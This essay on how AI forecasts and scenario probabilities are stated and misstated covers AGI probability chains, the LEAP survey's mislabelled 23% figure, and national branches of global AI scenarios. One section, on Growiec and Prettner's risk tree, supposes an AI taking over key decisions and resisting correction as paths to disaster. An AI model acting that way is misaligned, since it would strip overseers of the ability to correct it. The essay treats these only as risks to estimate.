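| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| People find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
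| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| A severe depression does not derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The lowest value, 16%, comes from comparing computers with brains. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that 2023 hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain and would improve at most about 100-fold in 15 years. AGI might need far less computation than a brain, or far more, so they combined their hardware forecast with a wide range of possible computing requirements.

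The chain mixes all three meanings of progress. The first three steps are about capability, the robot and chip steps are largely about making enough of the technology for wide use, and the regulation step is about permission. Someone who cared only about capability would stop at 3.8%, almost ten times the final figure, although a war could interrupt the capability steps too.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a small number. They said the method is fair if the steps leave out no other route to AGI and each probability assumes the earlier steps, and they thought they had met both requirements. For example, they assumed that on the way to transformative AGI, firms would build chip factories much faster than they do now, and war and regulation would be more likely than otherwise.

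One critic objected mainly to the first three steps and was most sceptical of the 16% for cost, because AI already matched people at some visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that the comparison with brains implied. Another objected mainly to the method and thought the first five steps mattered more than the last five. This critic also argued that the probabilities for the last five, which together give a 62% chance that something derails progress, did not properly take the first five as given. Much of the risk from war came from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, but a world that had massively expanded chip production would depend on Taiwan much less. Heavy regulation would have slowed work on algorithms and hardware, so a world in which those had succeeded had probably avoided it. And if the first five steps have only a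 1% chance of happening by 2043, then where they do happen, they probably finish just before the deadline, leaving hardly any time for a derailment.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders replied that the last five steps don't assume the first five have happened. The first five give the chance of reaching transformative AGI if nothing disrupts the work, and the last five give the chance that nothing disrupts it in a world otherwise on track to reach it. They conceded that their figure for war might be too high because the present concentration of chip-making in Taiwan had influenced them.

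The reply makes the multiplication consistent, but it replaces a condition people could observe (five things have happened) with one they can't (those five things would have happened without a disruption). If the first five steps must actually have happened, 62% looks much too high. If the world only has to be on track, and is barely on track, even a short delay would push it past 2043, and 62% might be too low. Readers who don't know which condition the forecasters meant can't tell whether to raise or lower the figure.

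Raising the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 90% increases the final answer from 0.40% to 0.51%. Removing every possible derailment brings it to only 1.1%. Raising the probability of the cost step from 16% to 50% brings it to 1.2%, so for a reader with limited time, the cost of computation is worth examining before the risk of war.

Success at one step is also evidence that the earlier steps happened early. Suppose the 60% for algorithms consists of a 30% chance of having them by 2033 and a 30% chance of getting them between 2033 and 2043. Suppose the next step, fast learning, has a 60% chance if the algorithms come early and 20% if they come late, because there is less time left for training. Its overall probability is then 40%, as in the table. But of every 24 futures in which both steps succeed, 18 had early algorithms, so the early share has risen from half to three quarters.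 Anyone estimating the third step should therefore assume more time is left than they did for the second. Forecasters who consider each step afresh will tend to miss this and set the later probabilities too low.

Success at one step can also make up for a shortfall at another. Suppose five independent quantities have symmetrical distributions, so each has an even chance of being above average. The chance that all five are above average is 1/32, or about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 1/2. If very efficient algorithms can compensate for expensive chips, the forecast is closer to the second case. The cost step allows for some of this compensation because it combines software needs with hardware progress, but the chain still requires separate successes in learning, robots and production.

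Events could also speed progress up. One critic proposed three: an international race to build AGI, breakthroughs made by an early and expensive AGI, and a boom in investment. The critic gave each an invented 5% chance of putting an off-track world back on course for transformative AGI by 2043. The chance of at least one doing so is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Since 99% of worlds start off track in this calculation, the probability of transformative AGI rises from 0.4% to about 14%. The critic granted that a world decades behind schedule would be hard to get back on course, but even a 1% chance for each event would give about 3%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's side accepted that including such events was very reasonable and would give much higher numbers.

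### More than one path

Growiec and Prettner avoid part of this problem by drawing a tree with more than one path to the same outcome. Their outcome is "doom", which means human extinction or permanent disempowerment caused by AI. The tree has four probabilities:

- *p*₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives within a chosen period.
- *p*₂ is the chance that AI then takes over the most important decisions, with no way for people to interfere.
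- *p*₃ is the chance that, after a takeover, the AI's goals conflict with human flourishing.
- *p*₄ is the chance that an AI whose goals were good at first resists correction when circumstances change.

People can therefore meet disaster because the AI had bad goals from the start, or because it had good ones that later went wrong and that nobody could fix:

p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

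If all four values are 0.5, the paths have probabilities of 12.5% and 6.25%, which add up to about 19%. A single chain that ended with *p*₃ would miss a third of the risk. The factor (1 − *p*₃) prevents double counting.

Growiec and Prettner chose the names and values in the next table as illustrations. They found no expert estimates of the four steps. The last column omits *p*₁, so it gives the probability of doom if transformative AI arrives.

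| Illustration | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | p(doom) | p(doom) if transformative AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | 38% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | 68% |

The top two rows have almost the same overall risk but imply different reactions to news that transformative AI had arrived. Someone with the agnostic view should double their estimate of doom, while someone with the other view would have no reason to change theirs, because they were already certain it would arrive.

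Four steps are easier to estimate than ten, but the probability of each must still be conditional on the steps before it. Growiec and Prettner note that short timelines leave researchers little time to work on alignment. *p*₃ should therefore be higher for the next five years than for the next fifty, so forecasters cannot combine *p*₁ from a forecast for 2030 with *p*₃ from one for 2100.

The tree also settles some questions by assumption. It assigns zero probability to doom without an AI takeover, which leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse, as Growiec and Prettner acknowledge. In their model, growth can explode only after a takeover, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. The probability of a takeover given explosive growth is therefore 100% in the tree, whatever values a user chooses for the four steps.

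## What a percentage is a share of

Growiec and Prettner make clear which futures each of their probabilities of doom is a share of. Many published percentages about AI have no such label, so readers have to guess. In one well-documented case, researchers mislabelled their own published percentage.

### Three questions behind one number

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) consists of 339 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in industry. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same surveys. In the first survey, in summer 2025, all three groups read the descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress that the survey of economists later used.

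Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues published the first results in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025. They wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid description. They contrasted this with AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026–29.

Instead of that chance, respondents had estimated "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each description at the end of 2030 as the best match for AI progress. In a footnote, Murphy and colleagues described yet another question, about the probability that the panel would choose each description.

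Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out the mismatch. titotal, a blogger on the same forum, then worked through it in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey of AI experts* (2025). The researchers had mixed up three questions:

- How likely is it that progress will be rapid? (This is what the main text reported.)
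- How likely is it that the panel will say progress was rapid? (This is what the footnote described.)
- What share of the panelists will say progress was rapid? (This is what respondents read.)

In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance and doesn't fully trust the panel. If progress is rapid, the expert thinks there is a 90% chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common answer. If progress is not rapid, the expert thinks there is still a 20% chance of that answer. So:

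P(panel says "rapid") = (23% × 90%) + (77% × 20%) = 20.7% + 15.4%, or about 36%

The answer is well above 23% because most futures are not rapid, which gives the panel many more chances to say "rapid" wrongly than to miss a rapid future. If the panel has a 10% chance of being wrong in either case, the answer is 28%. For an expert who gives rapid progress an 80% chance, the same error rate lowers the answer to 74%. An expert's belief about progress matches their prediction about the panel only if they trust the panel completely or expect its two kinds of mistake to cancel out.

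To estimate the share of panelists, suppose that the panel has 57 members and that 49 of them will say "rapid" if progress is rapid and 11 if it isn't. The best single guess depends on how the institute scores it. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best guess is the average over all futures, (23% × 49) + (77% × 11), which is about 20 panelists, or 35%. If the penalty is simply the size of the error, the best guess is the median, 11 panelists or about 20%. According to titotal, the institute uses the squared error. (At one point the post has 13 panelists instead of 11, which would raise the 35% to 37%, but the post's other figures fit 11.)

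The 23% and the 36% are shares of futures, while the 35% is a share of votes. In 100 futures with 57 votes each, the panelists cast 5,700 votes, of which (23 × 49) + (77 × 11) = 1,974, or 35%, are for "rapid". One of the report's authors, replying to Bouchard, at first defended presenting the survey answers as probabilities. They are probabilities in one sense, since 35% is the chance that a randomly chosen panelist in a randomly chosen future will say "rapid", but this is different from the chance of rapid progress.

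The 36% and the 35% are close only because titotal chose similar numbers for the two calculations. Suppose instead that the panel always reaches the right verdict but by a narrow margin, so that 60% of panelists say "rapid" when progress is rapid and 30% do when it isn't. The chance that "rapid" is the most common answer is then 23%, while its expected share of the votes is 37%.

Bouchard compared this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't show whether the forecaster gives the candidate a 70% or a 90% chance of winning. The survey answers have the same problem. The next table shows the belief that an answer of 23% would imply under three invented views of how the panel would vote.

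| Share saying "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share saying "rapid" if it isn't | Belief in rapid progress behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 86% | 19% | 6% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

The middle row represents titotal's expert. If all the respondents had thought about the panel that way and answered the question as asked, their 23% would mean they considered rapid progress very unlikely.

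### What the respondents thought they were answering

Many respondents probably answered a different question from the one they were asked. The descriptions of the three scenarios are long, and titotal noted that no reminder of the question follows them. Before the descriptions, the researchers also asked respondents to select the scenario that "best represents your views", which sounds like a request for their own opinion about AI. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said on the forum that he had misread the question. The researchers dropped another question, on students' use of AI, because so many people had misinterpreted it.

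This also affects the comparison between experts and the public. The public's average for "rapid" was 26%, slightly above the experts' 23%, although across the whole survey the public expected less progress than experts in 71% of comparisons. Members of the public may actually think rapid progress is more likely. They may also have expected a panel of AI experts to be enthusiastic about AI, or have been unsure and spread their answers more evenly over the three options.

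By 2 December 2025 the institute had corrected the report. The new version says that "the average expert thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. The institute also changed its announcement on the forum. At least one copy of the original report is still online, so readers may find either version.

The researchers gave titotal three reasons for thinking that the question was defensible and the error minor. The main one was that they wanted to be able to score the forecasts. People may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, so a forecast of "rapid progress" might never be settled as right or wrong, but anyone can count a panel's votes. This is a good reason to ask about the panel, but it doesn't explain why they asked for a share of votes. The survey of economists, which Karger also helped to run, avoided the problem by asking how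 likely each scenario was to win the panel's vote.

Karger also argued that a panel is more trustworthy than any one member. If an expert will say "rapid" whatever happens, his view of AI is worthless, but his prediction of what his colleagues will say could still be useful. titotal replied that one question can't separate a forecaster's view of AI from their prediction of the panel's answers. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognise it, or may think that the panelists will answer at random.

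The third defence was that the error had no large effect on any of the report's five main findings, each of which had several pieces of evidence behind it. titotal accepted that the rest of the report was not in doubt, but replied that this question was one of only a few, out of 18, about AI progress in general, and the one readers were most likely to quote. Both points seem right. The 23% can't be used as a probability of rapid progress, but the finding that experts expect slower progress than company leaders do also rests on forecasts about jobs and mathematics. If respondents expected some panelists to say "rapid" wrongly, their real belief may be below 23%, which would make the contrast stronger.

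titotal would have asked respondents directly how likely each scenario was, then how likely each was to be the panel's most common choice, and then what share of the panel would agree with them if progress turned out to be rapid. The institute could never score the first answer, but it could score the others, and respondents who saw the questions next to each other would be less likely to confuse them. A commenter on the post pointed out one advantage of asking about other people, which is that respondents may be more honest when they don't have to state their own view.

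### Three boxes for every future

Bouchard had earlier objected to the words "best matching". With only three options and no "none of these", a future in which AI barely improved after 2025 would count as slow progress, even though the slow description includes robots doing housework and AI taking on freelance programming.

Bouchard thought that description had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of coming true by the end of 2030, and noted that forecasters on Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until mid-2032. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. METR's tests have since supported those panelists' view on software.

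The report gave slow progress 28%, and Murphy and colleagues described this in their summary as the chance that progress would "plateau at close-to-current levels". Even if the 28% were a probability, it would cover all slow progress, not just a plateau. Suppose that progress is slow in 28 of 100 futures, and that AI barely improves in 10 of those 28. The chance of a plateau is then 10%, and the other 18 futures are closer to the slow-progress description that respondents read.

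The same thing happens at the top of the scale. In its original announcement, the institute reported a 23% chance of a scenario in which AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, shortens years of research to days and weeks, outcompetes every human software engineer and independently develops new cancer cures. A future with all of these except the novels would still match the rapid description best. The chance that everything on the list happens is therefore lower than the chance that "rapid" is the best match, and perhaps much lower.

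The report's author agreed to add the words "best matching" wherever the results appeared. But he defended using only three scenarios, arguing that more would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other questions covered the extremes. That is a fair tradeoff as long as readers know what each scenario includes.

Bouchard still worried that respondents might treat the lowest description as the least progress they could reasonably expect. Wording can affect answers. In a survey the institute published in 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning. The report's author thought this showed how hard it is to elicit very small probabilities, more than how wording affects answers in general.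 He is probably right that the effect on a figure like 23% would be far smaller. The institute could measure that effect by giving half of a future sample a fourth description, in which AI hardly improves.

### The year 2050 and the missing 20%

A date can also be reported without its condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on the panel expects AGI by 2050. The institute surveyed the panel in April and May 2026. Respondents first gave the probability that more than half of the panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then forecast the year, assuming that this would happen.

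The institute defined AGI as an AI system on commercial sale that can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in it, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. (In a footnote it gave a different definition, a system that beats the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks. An AI could be better than nine professionals in ten without being better than the best one, so the footnote describes a harder target.)

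The median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the estimated chances were 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. These three percentages are shares of the futures in which AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying each by 80% converts it to a share of all futures.

| AGI arrives | Share of futures with AGI before 2100 | Share of all futures |
|---|---|---|
| By 2039 | 25% | 20% |
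| By 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| By about 2057 | 62.5% | 50% |
| By 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| Before 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40%, but the heading above the result gives 2050 without the condition, so someone who read only the heading would assume 50%. The overall median comes later, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% × 80% = 50%. If the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065, the overall median falls in 2057 or 2058.

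The gap between the conditional and overall medians grows as the chance of AGI before 2100 falls. Someone who puts that chance at 40% could still give a conditional median of 2050, but would have no overall median before 2100 because the overall chance would stay below 50%. Superforecasters gave an 80% chance and a conditional median of 2047, so they do expect AGI slightly sooner than the experts. But conditional medians can also put groups in the wrong order. A hypothetical third group that gave a 50% chance and a conditional median of 2045 would seem to expect AGI soonest, yet its overall chance of AGI by 2045 would be only 25%, compared with about 31% for the experts.

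The 40% is only an illustration, because the two medians behind it may come from different people, as in the example of Ana, Ben and Carla. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of AGI by 2050, given that it arrives before 2100, at 90%, 50% and 20%, in the same order. Their overall chances of AGI by 2050 are then about 86%, 40% and 6%. The median is 40%, which equals the product of the two medians. If their conditional chances were 20%, 90% and 50% instead, both medians would stay the same, but the overall chances would be 19%, 72% and 15%, with a median of 19%.

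Experts who think AGI is likely probably also tend to expect it sooner, which would make the 40% roughly right. To check this, the institute would have to multiply each expert's two answers and take the median of the products.

### Overlapping scenarios

The same panel also estimated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture, and level 10 is an event comparable to the rise of humans. In the 2025 report, experts gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8 and a 32% chance of reaching at least level 9.

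These two figures overlap, since every future that reaches level 9 also reaches level 8. Adding them would give 95% and wrongly imply only a 5% chance of AI being less important than electricity, when the experts' figure was 37%.

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute instead gave separate figures of 35% for level 8, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. These add up to 70%, which is comparable to the 63% from 2025, so experts' expectations of AI had risen. Comparing the 63% with the 35% for level 8 alone would wrongly suggest that their expectations had fallen sharply.

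Overlap between scenarios distorts people's percentages more when they have to add up to 100%. Suppose two scenarios are "a few companies dominate AI" and "AI causes large job losses". Out of 100 futures, the first comes true in 40, the second in 20, and both in 15. If workshop organisers ask for two percentages that sum to 100%, participants who keep the ratio of 40 to 20 will write 67% and 33%. The 33% is far above the real 20% chance of large job losses, and the two percentages leave out the 55 futures in which neither scenario comes true.

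The organisers could ask for each probability separately, without requiring them to add up to 100%. Or they could redefine the scenarios so they don't overlap: domination without job losses (25%), job losses without domination (5%), both (15%) and neither (55%).

### Dropping a scenario and rescaling the rest

Suppose the organisers of an exercise assign probabilities of 45% to slow progress, 40% to moderate progress and 15% to rapid progress. They then drop slow progress because they find it too uninteresting to plan for, and rescale the other two probabilities to sum to 100%. Moderate progress becomes 40/55, or 73%, and rapid progress becomes 15/55, or 27%.

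The 27% is the correct probability of rapid progress if progress isn't slow, but it is nearly double the overall probability of 15%. In the earlier example of a government choosing between training and backup systems, backup systems were better if the chance of a take-off was above 25%. Using 27% instead of 15% would therefore lead the government to build backup systems when training was the better choice. The conditional median for AGI is rescaled in the same way, because it leaves out the 20% of futures without AGI and treats the remaining 80% as the whole.

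Rescaling is correct when new evidence has ruled out a scenario, but only if that evidence was equally likely under each remaining scenario. Evidence that rules out slow progress will often favour rapid progress over moderate. If a surprisingly good test result was twice as likely under rapid progress as under moderate, the weight on rapid progress should double, and its probability becomes 30/70, or 43%, rather than 27%.

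### Different end dates

One forecaster gives an event a 30% chance by the end of 2030, and another gives it a 40% chance by the end of 2040. The second forecaster is probably more sceptical, even though the second figure is higher. If the chance of the event is the same every year from the end of 2026, 30% by 2030 implies 71% by 2040, and 40% by 2040 implies 14% by 2030.

Converting the figures like this is better than comparing them directly, but the assumption of a constant yearly chance can be quite wrong. In the LEAP survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by the end of 2030, and a 60% chance by the end of 2040. If the yearly chance were constant, the 20% would imply only about 47% by the end of 2040. The experts evidently expected AI to get better at mathematics over time. A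 researcher comparing two groups should therefore ask both about the same date.

Even "by 2030" is ambiguous, because it can mean by the start of that year or by its end. For a technology that people expect to advance quickly, those twelve months could account for much of the difference between two forecasts.

### How to repair a percentage

Writers can avoid most of these errors by stating, along with the percentage, the full set of futures they are considering, the condition, the date, and who will judge whether the condition and the outcome have occurred. They should also give the conditional, joint and overall probabilities together. Here is an example with invented figures, about whether an electricity grid will need planned power cuts.

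| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Full set | All futures from now to the end of 2030, including those with no further AI progress |
| Condition | AI progress is rapid (probability 15%) |
| Outcome and date | At least one week of planned power cuts during 2030 |
| Judges | For the condition, the most common choice of a panel named in advance; for the outcome, the grid operator's records |
| Conditional probability | 40% of the futures with rapid progress have the power cuts |
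| Joint probability | 15% × 40% = 6% of all futures have both |
| Overall probability | 6% + (85% × 10%) = 14.5% of all futures have the power cuts |

The last row also depends on an estimated 10% chance of power cuts if progress is not rapid. An engineer designing a grid for a world of rapid AI progress needs the 40%. An insurer whose policy pays out only if rapid progress and power cuts both occur needs the 6%. A hospital deciding whether to buy generators needs the 14.5%, because its patients need electricity whatever the reason for the cuts.

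The writers define rapid progress as whatever the panel most often calls rapid, which also makes the first two of titotal's questions the same. The drawback is that the 15% now includes the chance that the panel is wrong, so a forecaster who distrusts the panel should say so.

For AGI, the corrected statement would be that, in spring 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and that this implies a chance of roughly 40% by 2050. The 40% is both the joint probability and the overall probability of AGI by 2050, because AGI can't arrive by 2050 without arriving before 2100.

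The 23% from the 2025 report is harder to fix. The institute could correct the sentence that reports it, but it can't calculate what respondents believed about rapid progress without knowing how they expected the panel to vote and which question they thought they were answering.

If the writers have studied only the futures in which the condition holds, they can still give a range for the overall probability, as in the earlier example with a "none of these" category. For the power cuts, the range is 6% to 91% (6% + 85%). That is too wide to help the hospital much, but giving it should keep readers from treating the 40% as the overall risk.

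## Ways of adding a national branch to a global scenario

The power-cut example combined a global development, rapid AI progress, with a national one, planned power cuts on one country's grid. Whether rapid progress leads to power cuts depends on the country, for instance on how much spare power it has and whether anyone wants to build data centres there. A national branch is one of several ways events could go in a particular country within a global scenario.

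Governments want national branches because the same AI can affect two countries very differently. In the UK government's Transformation Economy scenario, where two American companies dominate AI, the United States would collect much of the profit and could threaten to cut off foreign customers such as the UK. The effects also depend on labour law. If firms in two countries automate the same office work, a country that lets employers dismiss staff at a month's notice might see a jump in unemployment, while one that makes them negotiate with unions first might see a long period in which hardly any young people find office jobs.

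Countries also start with different industries and alliances. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, gives the example of the Netherlands, where ASML is the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print advanced chips. This gives the Dutch government something to bargain with. The United Arab Emirates has become the first international partner in Stargate, an American data-centre initiative, and has accepted that it will depend on the United States in return for access to American AI.

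Planners can add national detail in four main ways. They can work out what a global scenario implies for a country, write one national scenario to match each global one, write several national branches within each global scenario, or ask the country's officials to act out their response.

### Reading implications off a global scenario

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* uses the simplest design. It describes its scenarios as global in scope but focuses mainly on what they would mean for the UK. In Slow Burn, for example, AI progress slows after 2028 and investors lose confidence. Credit tightens, British firms invest less and many start-ups collapse, which holds back UK growth for a while but doesn't cause a recession.

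This design takes little work and gives the whole government a common starting point. The Government Office for Science wants each policy team to take the same five futures and ask what they would mean for its own area. The health and finance ministries can then plan for the same world, even if they worry about different parts of it. The design also suits countries that don't build the most advanced AI, because many of the decisions that matter to them will be made abroad.

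The drawback is that each global scenario contains only one version of the UK. A fall in AI share prices could cause a British recession if, say, British banks had lent heavily to companies building data centres. The writers had to choose one outcome and chose no recession, but readers may assume that this follows from the global events. A finance ministry preparing for a recession would have to notice the choice and reverse it.

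The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) adds even less national or regional detail. It identified 20 policy options for Europe that perform well in all five of its global scenarios. This is a sensible way to choose policies whose success depends mainly on how AI develops, but it is less helpful when success depends on Europe itself. For example, a set of global scenarios doesn't explore whether the EU could adopt any of the 20 options in time. CFG points out elsewhere that the EU took more than three years to pass its AI Act, while AI development kept speeding up.

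Some reports with a region in the title contain no regional scenarios. The appliedAI Institute says its *AI Scenarios for Europe* offers only projections of AI capabilities, not full scenarios.

### Leaving national policy out

The UK scenarios assume that the UK government does not intervene, even though they are written for the people who would carry out any intervention. This assumption makes the scenarios useful for testing policy.

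Suppose a finance ministry wants to know how much a retraining programme would help in the Transformation Economy scenario, where unemployment rises to recession levels. It needs to compare unemployment with and without the programme. If the scenario's writers had already assumed that the government would retrain displaced workers, the unemployment figures would already include the benefits, and the programme would appear to achieve very little.

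Climate researchers made the same choice for the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five accounts of how societies and economies could develop over the 21st century. The SSPs include no new climate policies and assume that climate change has no significant effect on development. *Health in the New Scenarios for Climate Change Research* says that these assumptions may be unrealistic but are necessary. Researchers use the pathways to study climate policies and the effects of climate change, so they can't build either into the starting point.

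The drawback is that the result is not a forecast for the country. Transformation Economy describes the unemployment the UK could expect if its government did not respond, but a British government facing recession-level unemployment would almost certainly act. The figure could therefore be wrong even if AI developed exactly as described. The Government Office for Science also thinks public trust could be one of the most important influences on how widely people use AI, particularly if distrust leads the government to intervene, but such intervention is outside the report's scope. In Slow Burn, populist parties campaign against AI, but the scenario can't cover what they would do if they won.

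It is also hard to remove a country's policies completely. In Augmented Growth, allied countries agree on shared safety standards. If the UK is one of them, its government has already made a policy decision. Even doing nothing new means keeping today's taxes, benefits and employment laws, which will suit some futures better than others.

Leaving out national policy works better for the UK than it would for the United States. A new British law on AI would probably have little effect on the rest of the world. American export controls affect which chips Chinese companies can buy, and American safety rules could slow down several of the leading developers. A set of scenarios with no American intervention would therefore leave out one of the main influences on AI everywhere. American planners could avoid this by leaving out only domestic measures, such as unemployment benefits, and treating export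 controls as part of the global scenario. The scenarios would then work well for testing benefits but poorly for testing export controls.

### One national scenario for each global one

Environmental researchers have been connecting global and local scenarios for much longer than AI researchers have. Zurek and Henrichs (2007), in *Linking scenarios across geographical scales in international environmental assessments*, distinguish five degrees of connection: equivalent, consistent, coherent, comparable and complementary. Roughly, equivalent scenarios have the same story at both scales, while complementary ones each add something the other doesn't cover. They also list five ways for the teams at each scale to write their scenarios: jointly, in parallel, by going back and forth, one after the other, or independently.

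They conclude that how closely to connect a national branch to the global scenario depends on the subject and on whether the aim is education, scientific exploration or help with a decision. For AI, a loose connection is enough for a ministry that only wants its staff to think about the future, but a researcher who wants to add up national plans needs a tight one. If six countries each wrote a scenario in which they bought a fifth of the world's AI chips, each scenario might look reasonable on its own, but together they would need 20% more chips than existed.

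Linking a national scenario tightly to a global one also has drawbacks. *Linking Futures across Scales* (Biggs, Raudsepp-Hearne and colleagues, 2007) discusses the benefits and drawbacks of linking scenarios, drawing mainly on the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large international study of the world's ecosystems. Writing matched scenarios takes extra time and money, and people who know a country well may not believe a national story that its writers have changed to fit a global one.

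The UK's climate pathways show how to match a national branch to a global scenario. By 2018 the UK had detailed projections of its future climate, based on global pathways for greenhouse gases, but it had no British version of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). A planner could look up how hot summers might become in a particular region but had no matching account of who would live there or how they would earn a living. Pedde, Harrison, Holman and colleagues (2021) set out to develop a UK version of the SSPs in *Enriching the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways to co-create consistent multi-sector scenarios for the UK*.

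The British version of the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) builds on the global SSPs and an existing European version. Each of the five global pathways has one British counterpart: Sustainability, Middle of the Road, Regional Rivalry, Inequality and Fossil-fuelled Development. Researchers added British detail through workshops, interviews and questionnaires. According to the UK Climate Resilience Programme, the participants came from all four UK nations and from fields such as agriculture, water and infrastructure.

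The UK Centre for Ecology & Hydrology (UKCEH) publishes a narrative for each pathway, with a diagram of how its social and economic drivers affect each other. Tables show trends in 50 variables in a "semi-quantitative" form, which is more definite than a story but less exact than a projection. For some variables, the researchers also produced numbers for each part of the country, which the Met Office's *UK Climate Resilience Programme* page describes as data on a grid, running to 2100. A follow-up project extended the first version to more places, dates and sectors.

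Nobody seems to have done all of this for AI, but the steps would carry over fairly easily.

| Step | UK climate pathways | A possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the global set | Five SSPs | Five global AI scenarios |
| Consult people who know the country | Farmers, water companies and others from the four nations | Employers, unions, hospitals and AI companies |
| Show how the drivers connect | One diagram for each pathway | How access to foreign AI affects wages, jobs and tax revenue |
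| Describe the trends | 50 variables | Office jobs, electricity used by data centres, spending on foreign AI |
| Add local numbers | Data on a grid to 2100 | Jobs at risk in each town by 2030 |

In the climate process, people agree on a story and on how its parts connect before anyone produces numbers, so a reader who doubts a number can trace it back to an assumption. The AI version would have to be much quicker. A few years of consultation do little harm when the climate pathways run to the end of the century, but a set of AI scenarios for 2030 that took three years to write would be nearly useless by the time it appeared.

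Matching works best when people need to combine results. For example, if a study of British flooding and a study of world food prices both use the Inequality pathway, a planner can read them together. Jon Stenning of Cambridge Econometrics, who led the follow-up project, said this common basis was one of its main benefits.

But a one-to-one match still allows only one version of the country in each world. If the world becomes more unequal, a country could become either more or less so, and a matched set can include only one of these outcomes. Because the British version of a global scenario is far more detailed than a few sentences about the UK, readers may be even less likely to notice that the country could have developed differently.

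Global pathways can also miss local effects. *Biodiversity and ecosystem services require IPBES to take novel approach to scenarios* considers whether IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, should extend the SSPs to its own subject. It warns that this would be a lot of work and might oversimplify how local people, wildlife and land use affect one another. AI could have similar local effects. If a town's call centre replaces its staff with AI, nearby shops lose customers and young people move away, which makes the town less attractive to the next employer. A writer working down from the global scenario could easily overlook these effects, which someone from the town would probably notice.

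### Several branches within each global scenario

The third design keeps the global scenario fixed and varies what happens in the country. Climate researchers do something similar when they combine pathways for society with pathways for greenhouse gases. They keep the two sets separate because one kind of society could produce several levels of emissions. When they combine a pathway from each set, they sometimes have to adjust the social story or its numbers so that the combination makes sense.

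Someone planning for AI would begin by listing the national drivers that matter most. Chatham House lists strategies for "middle powers", countries that can't match the United States or China in AI but don't want to depend on them completely.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialise | Becomes indispensable in one part of the AI supply chain | The Netherlands | The technology changes, or a foreign company buys the national one |
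| Align | Commits to American or Chinese AI | United Arab Emirates | The superpower changes its priorities |
| Share | Pools money and bargaining power with other countries | European Union | Members fail to coordinate |
| Hedge | Mixes foreign suppliers and builds its own systems where independence is essential | Japan | High costs, and suspicion from all sides |

The same strategy would have different results in different global scenarios. A country that hedged with freely available models would gain independence but have worse AI in Transformation Economy, where those models lag behind. This disadvantage would be much smaller in Open Frontier. Alignment with the United States would bring the largest advantage in Transformation Economy, but an aligned country would also have the most to lose there if the two quarrelled.

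Some combinations may not make sense. Transformation Economy has the lowest possible score for global cooperation, but a planner could probably still keep the sharing branch there by making the group of partners smaller. A few close neighbours could build a data centre together even while the great powers were at odds. Climate researchers similarly adjust a social pathway to fit.

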